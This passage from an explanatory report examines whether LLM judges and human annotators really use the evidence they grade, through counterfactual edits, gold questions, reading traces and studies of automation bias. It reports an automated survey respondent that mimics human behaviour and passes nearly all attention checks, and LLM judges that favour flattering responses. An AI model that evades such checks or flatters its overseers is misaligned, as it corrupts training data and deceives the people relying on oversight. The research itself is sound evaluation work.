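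The control edit should resemble the reversal in every way except that it leaves the right verdict unchanged. Khanbayov and Kurban edited images, and editing software can leave marks that a judge might react to. Their usual control was a re-encoded copy of the image, which has no such marks. For eight judges they also tried a stricter control, in which they used the same software to edit an irrelevant part of the image. The net flip rates under the two controls differed by 2.5 points on average, though by as much as 12.5 points for one judge on one small dataset. For text, a developer can have the model that wrote the reversals also write the controls, by rewriting an irrelevant sentence.

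### Reversing the response or the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that grades health advice. They took 500 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for which clinicians wrote grading criteria, and picked one criterion for each conversation. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, then judged each response separately. There were 493 usable pairs.

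| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 186 | 37.7% |
| Both wrong | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Satisfied" for both | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Violated" for both | 112 | 22.7% |

The verdict changed as it should in 37.7% of pairs, slightly better than the 25% expected from a judge that tossed a coin. The judge accepted 59% of the responses written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, which gives a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 0.5.

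The study had no control edit. The pairs with two wrong verdicts can partly substitute for one, because a judge that answers at random would produce as many of them as pairs with two right verdicts. Subtracting them leaves a net flip rate of about 20 points. Bagaria and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, which lets answers vary from run to run and may explain some of the judge's inconsistency. Some pairs may also have been faulty, even though the researchers inspected them by hand, because a small model won't always write a response that clearly meets or fails a medical criterion.

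In another experiment, the responses stayed the same, but Mistral-7B rewrote the criterion to mean its opposite. The judge correctly changed its verdict in 16.8% of 1,000 cases with responses from a Gemma model, and in 32.2% of about 1,000 cases with responses from a Llama model. In 82.4% of the Gemma cases, the judge answered "violated" for both the original criterion and its opposite.

That isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed version is "advises the patient not to see a doctor". A response that never mentions doctors violates both. The right verdict is certain to change only if the new criterion is the strict negation, "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". The judge did not habitually answer "violated", since it accepted about half of the responses in the other experiment. Responses that didn't address the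 criterion could therefore explain many of the unchanged verdicts.

Bagaria and colleagues also measured a blind baseline by training PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. Criteria containing words such as "fail" and "not" were more likely to get the verdict "violated".

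The judge may still have read every response, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most responses will be polite, but few will name the right drug and the right starting dose, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. Training the same classifier on doctors' verdicts as well would be more informative. If it predicted the model's verdicts much better than the doctors', the model would probably be relying too much on the wording of the criterion.

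### Swapping the reference answer

Lee and colleagues also made a counterfactual edit when they gave judges false reference answers. Each question had two references, one true and one false, and two responses, one matching each reference. Swapping the references therefore reversed the correct verdict on both responses. The table shows what some judges did on science questions when the reference was a false answer taken at random from another question.

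| Judge | Accepted the response that matched the false reference | Accepted the response that gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to reason at length | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| A judge that follows the reference | 100% | 0% |

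GPT-4o accepted the true answer and the answer that matched the reference equally rarely. It seems to have required a response to agree with both the reference and its own belief, which neither answer could do. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards grading by their own beliefs, since they accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the reference. GPT-5 mostly followed the reference, and most of its errors were accepting true answers that it should have rejected.

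A developer needs to test edits in both directions. GPT-4o accepted nearly all of the true answers when the reference was true and rejected 85.5% of them when the reference was false. But when the edit should have turned "incorrect" into "correct", its verdict changed at most 14% of the time. A developer who tested only edits that should turn "correct" into "incorrect" would have concluded that GPT-4o follows the reference well.

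GPT-4o processed the references that it overrode. Lee and colleagues examined 50 cases in which it gave the right verdict when it answered directly but the wrong one when it reasoned first. In all 50, the reasoning explicitly favored the model's own knowledge over the reference. In one case, the reference and the response both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o's reasoning gave Shere Khan as the correct answer, and it marked the response incorrect.

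The stronger the judge's belief was likely to be, the more it interfered. Judges lost more accuracy when the false reference named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it named someone obscure, and more on questions about facts that never change than on questions about facts that change quickly. A developer should therefore edit facts on which the judge has no firm belief to test whether it can follow a reference at all, and facts on which it has a firm belief to test whether that belief interferes.

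### Swapping the law

*Cited but Not Consulted* applies the method to legal decisions. Models read the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and decided whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. The researchers then kept the facts the same but asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The article has the same role here as a criterion in a rubric. For comparison, they also reworded the Article 8 question without changing its meaning. Each column of the table is based on at most 30 cases per model.

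| Model | Verdict changed after rewording | After swapping the article | After swapping, where the right verdicts differ | After naming a placeholder article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 33.3% | 48.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 31.0% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3% | 58.6% | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8% | 40.7% | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 10.0% |

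Swapping the article changed between 31% and 59% of verdicts, and rewording it changed between 14% and 23%. Subtracting the rewording rate from the swap rate gives a net flip rate of 17 to 35 points. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, changed 40% of its verdicts after the swap, so size alone made little difference. The figures are rough because there were so few cases, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.1 8B's swap rate of 58.6% runs from 41% to 76%.

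A low flip rate isn't always a failure, because a state may have violated both articles or neither. The researchers therefore repeated the test on cases where the state had violated exactly one of the two. A perfect model would change its verdict every time, but these models did so in only 21% to 53% of cases.

Part of this shortfall comes from limited ability. Llama 3 8B was right on only 48% of the original Article 8 questions, no better than guessing, so its low flip rate is weak evidence about whether it attended to the article. Qwen3-8B was right on 89% of the questions it answered. If it had been as accurate on Article 3, with independent errors, its verdict would have changed in 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 80% of the cases where the right verdict differed between the two articles, but it changed in only 48%. The model may have been worse at applying Article 3. It may also have judged whether the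 state had treated the person badly and given the same verdict for either article.

The placeholder, an invented authority, was meant to show how far verdicts move when the change has no legal content. It moved both Qwen models' verdicts more than the real article did. But it is a poor control, because a model could reasonably decide that no state can violate an article that doesn't exist. Rewording is a better control because it can't affect the right answer.

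The same paper also tested an edit that may not affect the right answer. The models read an excerpt from an American court decision and chose which of five legal holdings belonged in it. Replacing the name of the precedent in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 22% of their choices. The rest of the excerpt may have been enough to identify the holding, so a careful lawyer might not have changed many answers either. The models did better with confidentiality agreements, where the researchers swapped one contractual obligation for another. When the two obligations had different right answers, 50% to 67% of verdicts changed, though this result comes from at most 12 documents per model.

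### Editing the reason the judge gave

A developer may not know which fact decides a case, especially when the case is long and technical. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses the judge's explanation to choose which facts to change. Models decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials and gave their reasons for each rejection. Another model then edited the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied, and the first model decided again. If the stated reasons were the complete basis for the rejection, it should now have found the patient eligible.

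GPT-5 changed its verdict in 59.5% of cases. For five systems built on the older GPT-4.1, the rate ranged from 26.6% to 65.0%. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the edits found only about 80% of them valid, so even a perfect judge might have changed its verdict in well below 100% of cases.

An incomplete list of reasons would also lower the flip rate. If a patient is too old for a trial and also takes a prohibited drug, but the model lists only the age, the edit will change only the age. The patient will still be ineligible, and the model will be right to reject them again. When the researchers told one of the GPT-4.1 systems to list everything that would have to change, its flip rate rose from 48.9% to 57.7%. This method therefore tests whether an explanation is complete and true, and a judge that attended closely to the record can still fail it.

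### Edits that the judge doesn't perceive

The main objection to all these tests is that a verdict can't follow an edit the judge didn't perceive. When Khanbayov and Kurban edited photographs, human reviewers accepted only 70% of the edits in one dataset, and in 16 of the 30 rejected edits the new colour wasn't visible. The researchers dropped that dataset, but a model may also miss changes that people can see.

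In their main experiment, judges scored written reasoning about an image. One version of the reasoning was correct, and the other contained a false claim, for example that the tallest bar in a chart was blue. The researchers then edited the image to make the false claim true. They calculated two measures:

- The Verdict Grounding Score is a net flip rate. It is the share of verdicts on the false reasoning that change after the edit, minus the share that change when the researchers merely re-encode the image.
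- The detection rate is the share of cases in which the judge scores the correct reasoning above the false reasoning when it sees the original image.

Detection doesn't depend on the edit at all, so comparing the two measures can show how much of a low grounding score comes from edits that the judge missed. Under certain assumptions, Khanbayov and Kurban prove that

missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − control flips.

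The proof needs three main assumptions:

1. The image affects the verdict only through one detail, and what matters is whether the judge's reading of that detail agrees with the claim in the text.
2. The text contains no clue as to which version is true, and the judge scores both versions by the same rule.
3. When the judge misreads the original image, it never happens to see the false value.

Let *p*₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the detail correctly, and *p*₂ the share of edited images. By the first two assumptions, the judge prefers the correct reasoning exactly when it reads the original image correctly, so the detection rate is *p*₁. By the third, it never accepts the false claim before the edit. It accepts the claim afterwards only if it reads the new detail correctly, so the flip rate after the edit is *p*₂. The grounding score is *p*₂ minus the control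 flips, and the formula gives

*p*₁ − (*p*₂ − control flips) − control flips = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

"Missed edits" is therefore the judge's accuracy on the original images minus its accuracy on the edited ones. It is a net figure, like the gain from evidence in a removal test, because each case where the judge reads only the edited image correctly cancels out one where it reads only the original correctly.

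Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most recent of the nine judges in the main experiment, had an average detection rate of 0.87 and an average grounding score of 0.70 over four datasets. About 0.03 of its verdicts changed after the control, so

missed edits = 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14.

According to the formula, missed edits account for 14 of the 30 points between Gemini's 0.70 and 1.00, and control flips account for 3. The other 13 come from details that Gemini couldn't read in the original images either. A developer who saw only the 0.70 might wrongly conclude that Gemini ignored the image in 30% of cases.

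### Where the formula fails

The third assumption fails when the detail has only two possible values, because every misreading then gives the other value. Suppose the answer is always "yes" or "no", and a judge correctly reads 80% of the original images and 80% of the edited ones, with independent errors. Its detection rate is 0.80. Its verdict changes when it reads both images correctly or both incorrectly, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. With no control flips, the formula gives 12% missed edits, although the judge reads both sets of images equally well.

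Two of the four datasets have this problem, and they account for most of Gemini's average. On charts, where a bar can have many values, its missed edits came to 0.72 − 0.61 − 0 = 0.11. On the other dataset where a detail could take many values, it had perfect scores and missed no edits. The average of 0.14 is therefore only a rough guide to how many edits Gemini failed to perceive.

The first assumption can fail too, as it did for an older model, Llama 3.2 Vision. Each of the dataset's 22 questions showed a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asked for that state's capital. Llama scored the correct reasoning above the false reasoning every time, for a detection rate of 1.00. But its grounding score was 0.00 with no control flips, so the formula implies that its verdict never changed when the researchers highlighted a different state.

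Llama's scores did change in response to the edits. It scored each case out of 10, and the researchers applied a cutoff to turn the score into a verdict. The average score moved from 8.2 to 6.5 when the map changed, but individual scores rarely crossed the cutoff. The detection rate compares two scores directly, so it picks up differences that don't cross the cutoff. A developer with access to scores should compare them as well as the verdicts.

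Khanbayov and Kurban also checked the assumptions by asking some of the judges to report the detail itself. Llama's accuracy on the maps was 0.86 lower than its detection rate, although the proof requires the two to be equal.

### What a high detection rate rules out

If the text contains no clue, a judge that can't see the image will prefer the correct reasoning at most half the time. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore treat a low grounding score as a false alarm when the detection rate is above one half. Of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset (nine judges, four datasets), six had a grounding score below 0.20 and a detection rate above one half.

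Only two of the six are convincing. One is Llama on the maps, and the other is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a dataset of visual illusions and charts, where its grounding score was 0.19 and its detection rate was 0.71. In the other four, the detection rate was between 0.51 and 0.58, which could easily be chance with 16 to 104 cases each. Some judges also reached detection rates of 0.60 or more without the image, so the text may have contained clues after all.

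The general pattern is better supported. The grounding score was no higher than the detection rate in 35 of the 36 combinations. Khanbayov and Kurban had noticed this pattern before they worked out the theory, so they wrote down a prediction for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it. The prediction held on all four datasets.

It's less clear why judges miss edits. If the edits were too small to see, larger ones should flip more verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this with 511 edited charts in which they changed the height of a bar by different amounts. For three of the four judges, larger changes produced no more flips than smaller ones, and for the fourth the flip rate barely changed.

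The formula can count an edit as missed even if the judge saw it, because the proof defines the judge's "reading" as whatever value it uses for the verdict. If a judge sees that the bar is now blue but a strong expectation outweighs what it sees, the edit counts as missed. The objection therefore doesn't rule out that a judge relies on its priors. If a verdict stays the same after a clear and relevant change, it didn't depend on that piece of evidence, whatever the reason. A high detection rate rules out only the broader conclusion that the judge never uses the image.

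In practice, a judge will also mostly see unedited images, which Khanbayov and Kurban argue makes detection the more relevant measure. That is reasonable for ordinary cases, but developers often want a judge to catch unusual ones, and an edited image that contradicts the judge's expectations resembles those more closely than the original does.

### How far the objection applies to text

A judge can miss a small change to a picture because the change may hardly alter what the vision part of the model passes on. Edits to text avoid this problem, since a language model receives "48%" and "35%" as different tokens, but a judge can still overlook one changed word in a long document.

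The detection rate's equivalent for text is how often the judge catches a planted error when it has the original source. Selvam and Ghosh measured something close to this. Models wrote answers from the edited passages, and GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the answers with the originals. The judges flagged an error 84.6% of the time when an answer had adopted the false value, such as the 35% rise in attendance, and 66.7% of the time when it contained both the true and the false value. Some answers gave the true value despite the edited passages, presumably from the model's memory, and the judges flagged no errors in the 42 verdicts on those answers.

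These judges thus missed about 15% of plain contradictions even when the passages were unedited. To complete a counterfactual test, a developer would show them the same answers with the passages edited to make the false values correct. If the verdict changed in 80% of cases, that would be close to the most one could expect from judges that catch 85% of the errors, and it wouldn't mean they had ignored the passages in the other 20%.

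The exact formula is harder to apply to text. Many natural edits involve only two values, such as "rose" and "fell", which violates the third assumption. Most responses also make several claims, so the verdict may depend on claims other than the edited one. The formula works best with a response that makes a single claim about something with many possible values, such as a percentage.

The objection is also stronger against some of the text studies than others. In the rubric study, the pairs of responses serve as a detection test, and the judge got both verdicts right for only 37.7% of the pairs. A judge that struggles to separate good responses from bad ones may not understand a reversed criterion either, so its unchanged verdicts are weak evidence that it relied on priors. The legal study didn't test separately whether the models understood each article, although Qwen3-8B's accuracy on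 Article 8 makes a complete lack of understanding unlikely.

The objection mostly fails for swapped references. The judges compared responses with references accurately when the new reference agreed with their beliefs, and GPT-4o mentioned the false references in its reasoning before overruling them. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) describes another case in which models noticed the relevant text but didn't fully act on it. Language models graded computer science exams, and an ordinary edit by the instructor left them with conflicting instructions. Their scores stopped following the rubric, but their written comments still followed it. A developer looking only at the scores could have concluded that the models hadn't read the rubric.

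## Inattention among human annotators and reviewers

Companies that buy human labels can't retest an annotator on an edited case as they would a model, because the annotator may remember the original. They rely mostly on gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that crowdsourcing platforms mix in with the ordinary ones.

### How companies use gold questions

The crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower offered a typical system. Workers first took a test drawn from the gold set and had to score above 70% to join a job. The platform then inserted more gold questions at random without telling workers. If a worker's accuracy fell below 70%, the platform removed the worker and discarded all their labels.

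Discarding labels can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models work out whether "they" is singular or plural. The researchers had to discard the labels from 23 of 41 crowdworkers but still pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. In pilots, local students had cost $68.75 per 100 examples.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats one rule of thumb, that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. Someone who labels 400 items would get 20. According to *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), workers were most precise when each possible label was the right answer to the same number of gold questions. If instead the answer to nine gold questions in ten is "good", a worker who always answers "good"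 will easily pass a 70% threshold.

When annotators face only a few attention checks, a single lapse can get them excluded. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators labelled German TikTok comments about immigrants. Some items were checks that told them which answers to select, about ten per 100 items in the qualifying test and three per 100 in the main round. One annotator got two of three checks right and was excluded because the pass mark was 80%. Someone who gets 90% of such checks right would miss at least one of three, and so fail, 27% of the time. Another annotator passed the checks but hardly agreed with the others about which comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers excluded that person too, though low agreement can also come from an unusual opinion.

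### How workers learn to spot them

Gold questions are costly to write, so companies reuse them. A worker who sees the same question twice in a job may guess that it is a test, and workers who compare their questions can find the ones that everyone received. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* mentions workers flagging repeated gold questions when the pool is small.

Experienced workers also learn to recognize attention checks. On Mechanical Turk, about 95% of workers passed a hidden-instruction check that only 39% of students passed. When psychologists moved the instruction from a long block of text to a short introduction, only 25.5% of the workers passed. Students' pass rate also fell, to 2.2%, so the new check was harder for both groups, and familiarity explains only part of the workers' drop.

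One way to enlarge the pool of test items is "programmatic gold", in which software generates items from answers known to be correct, for example by introducing a known error. Another is to choose real items on which people strongly agree. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested annotators' understanding with four interview quotations whose labels had been nearly unanimous.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to select gold questions automatically. A pair of responses becomes a gold question if the model gives one of them a very high probability of being preferred. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the pairs when it was limited to the tenth it was most confident about.

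They then compared these realistic gold questions with obvious ones. Ninety people on the survey platform Prolific judged which response was safer in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like the others, while the rest saw the same two questions with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to select. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on the gold questions.

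| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions, passed both | Accuracy on other questions, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better, by 4.1 points. But each person's accuracy was based on only seven questions, so that advantage is less than a third of one question per person, and 90 people is a small sample. Someone who chooses at random also has a 25% chance of passing both gold questions.

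More gold questions make lucky passes rarer, but Liu and colleagues show mathematically that they bring the company less than standard statistics would suggest. In an ordinary test, the chance of a wrong conclusion shrinks exponentially as the number of questions, *n*, grows. Annotators, however, adjust their effort to what the test rewards. The gap between the company's result and the one it could get by observing effort directly therefore shrinks only in proportion to

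1 / √(*n* log *n*).

Increasing the number of gold questions from 25 to 100 cuts the gap by a factor of about 2.4. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred.

Gold questions chosen from pairs on which a reward model is certain can miss prior-driven verdicts. In most of the pairs in this experiment, the safer response refused or discouraged the request in its first sentence, so an annotator could score well by reading only that far and picking that response. The method finds people who answer at random, but people who judge by a reliable cue will pass unless some gold questions make that cue misleading.

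### How thoroughly preference annotators read

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, measured reading directly by blurring all the text on the screen, so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three hundred people on Prolific each compared ten pairs of AI responses, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The pairs came from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and unhelpful replies.

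On average, annotators spent at least 160 milliseconds on 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the responses. Some skipping is normal, because readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the". But the skipped words clustered near the ends of responses, and annotators skipped about 40% more words in the response they rejected than in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognise the worse response early and stop reading. People might also reject a response because they never reached its best part.

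Skimming did not clearly make the labels worse. Pairs of annotators who agreed had covered 58% of the words, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. Those who disagreed had read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, probably because they found the choice harder. Annotators who reread parts of the text agreed with each other more often. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because three people who all stop before the last paragraph can agree on a response whose last paragraph contains a dangerous error.

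The annotators returned to at least one section in 54% of comparisons. They most often returned to the response they ended up choosing, which they reread in 38% of comparisons, compared with 25% for the rejected response. This looks more like confirming a choice than testing it. The interface may have changed how people read, since several participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down, and everyone could tell that it recorded their mouse activity.

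A simpler test is to compare a person's ratings of the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people rated AI responses on a scale up to 100. One annotator saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a 47, and later a 1, to a response that only repeated the prompt. Of 683 pairs of identical or very similar items rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had ratings at least 15 points apart.

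In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention isn't the main cause of the inconsistent ratings. People may have no opinion about a greeting, or may form one on the spot from whatever they notice. They point out that annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and that the inconsistencies depended on content and wording. The attention checks are weak evidence, because people who pass them often take shortcuts elsewhere. The effect of content and wording is better evidence against purely random answering, but skimming also makes people sensitive to wording. PRISM participants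 also rated up to four responses to the same prompt together, so a plain greeting might deserve 100 beside three worse replies and 50 beside better ones.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Whatever caused the inconsistency, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. It's not known whether a reward model trained on the remaining labels would be better.

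### Surface features that raise ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people from PRISM to estimate what people reward. They compared responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts or between generous and strict raters couldn't explain the results. The participants had first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. Length, formatting and refusal language weren't on that list, yet they were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

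Some of this preference for length is reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more useful information and the typical response in the dataset had only 57 words. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave length less weight in their ratings, so participants weren't simply rewarding length. But the researchers could infer little from participants' general priorities. People who said that factual answers mattered most didn't give higher ratings to responses that scored well on a text-based measure of factual content. That measure may have been poor, since the same people did favour models that other participants considered factual. Chen and colleagues also cite Hosking and others, who found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

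A reward model trained on random labels can still score longer responses higher. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two small reward models on human preferences after reversing a share of the labels. With half reversed, the labels gave no information about which response was better. Yet one model's scores correlated with response length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 when it was trained on the original labels.

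Wu also measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing 32.6% halved the larger model's. An annotator who answers at random is wrong half the time, so these figures correspond to about a third and two-thirds of the annotators doing so. If one annotator in ten answers at random, about 5% of labels will be reversed, which should do limited damage.

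Real inattention is unlikely to be so evenly spread, because a person who skims will usually get the obvious pairs right and make mistakes on the close ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the models lost nearly all their ability to tell good responses from bad. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. Accuracy is also a poor indicator of mislabeling, since it fell by only 0.9 points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random.

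### Annotators who pass the work to a language model

An annotator can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Most measurements of this practice cover written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Veselovsky and others that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

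In one survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed the use of language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, perhaps because they are better at recognising it or have run more studies. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Six of the 44 left the suspect answers in their data with no special treatment. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

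Delegation is harder to detect in preference labels than in written answers, because a click on "Response A" has no writing style to examine. Choosing a label also takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so annotators have less reason to delegate it. The delegation rates for written answers therefore don't apply directly to preference labels.

Researchers disagree about how far AI has already contaminated online data. Westwood's automated respondent imitates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors, and it passed 99.8% of its attention checks. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Westwood says detection is probably practically impossible outside narrow situations. He suggests that researchers may have to return to student samples and to recruiting people by address.

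Rothschild and colleagues reply that this conflates three things: a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains an account on a survey platform without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated the second. Rothschild and colleagues consider the third much harder because platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch track accounts over time.

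Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which Andrew Gordon of Prolific and others looked for AI agents among online survey responses. They flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts.

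The detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, so the test doesn't show that the detector would catch an agent built to evade it. Prolific developed the detector and paid for the study. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that nobody can verify the results because Prolific hasn't made the tool available to outside researchers. The participants had high approval ratings, so a company that screens its annotators less strictly could see more AI use.

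Other researchers found higher rates. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that verified humans failed tests designed to detect AI about 2% of the time, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If agents always fail such tests and people fail 2% of the time, agents would make up about 4%, 8% and 39% of respondents on the three platforms. Mechanical Turk had the highest rate in both sets of results.

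Both sides also regard people as the larger problem at present. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, investigated accounts that looked like bots by showing them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. In 96% of cases, they gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine, and video interviews confirmed that real people ran such accounts. Many spoke little English and were trying to earn money from surveys meant for Americans.

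Annotators who get help from a chatbot matter most for training data, although Gordon's study was mainly about agents. These annotators have genuine accounts, normal histories and human mouse movements. Their labels will probably pass gold questions and pattern statistics, because the model did process the case, but they will also contain the model's preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose responses that flattered or agreed with the user about 50% of the time, while LLM judges chose them about 75–85% of the time. If 30% of annotators delegated to a model that chose the flattering response 80% of the time, that response would win 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to favor flattery, even though the people themselves did not. A developer who then tested an LLM judge against the labels would partly be comparing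 one model with another, and would overestimate the judge's agreement with people.

### Reviewers who approve what a machine has decided

Many reviewers see the machine's verdict before they give their own. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong verdict or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

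In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

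Wu instead planted errors in the software's record of people's choices. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. After four of each person's comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. They detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people detected none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

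People in the experiment may still have read the responses before choosing. The page showed only one response, so noticing the swap depended on memory, and some explanations still described the response the person had originally chosen. Some people may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task, but the wrong label would still end up in the data. The experiment also casts doubt on the common safeguard of making reviewers justify each approval in writing. People wrote justifications for choices they hadn't made, and these were no shorter or quicker to write than justifications for their real choices.

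Agreeing with a machine can be sound judgment rather than bias. If a system is right 99% of the time and the reviewer 90%, a reviewer who overrules it at every disagreement will make the results worse. But the company pays the reviewer to catch the 1% the system gets wrong, and a reviewer who always defers to it will catch none of those errors.

### Why people miss rare defects

As machines improve, their errors become rarer, and people are more likely to miss each one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this effect of rarity in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

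The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans and colleagues added mammograms with known results to a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in them. Radiologists missed 12% when half the cases in a session showed cancer.

When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner, because searches nearly always end with nothing found, and to want stronger evidence before they report a target. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that the extra misses came mainly from this stricter criterion, not from a loss of sensitivity. Someone who has approved 500 correct AI verdicts in a row can still recognise an error but needs a more glaring one before objecting.

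Airports try to counter this with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report it see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed one. The screener gets practice and immediate feedback, and the airport gets a record of how many projected threats each person catches.

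It is hard to tell whether projecting threat images helps screeners find real weapons, because real ones are too rare for a good comparison. Scores on projected threats could also rise because screeners have learned to recognise the stock images or the way the software inserts them, much as crowdworkers learn to recognise gold questions. The best support is indirect and comes from Wolfe and colleagues, who found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people's criterion at a better level during the long stretches that followed, when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

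Planting an occasional error may not have the same effect. Suppose one AI verdict in 1,000 is wrong and a company plants three more errors per 100 cases, the rate of checks in the main round of the TikTok study. About 97% of cases would still contain no error. Given time, the company could measure how many planted errors reviewers catch, but errors would still be rarer than one in ten, the rate at which Wolfe's volunteers already missed 16% of targets.

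## Using the checks in an oversight pipeline

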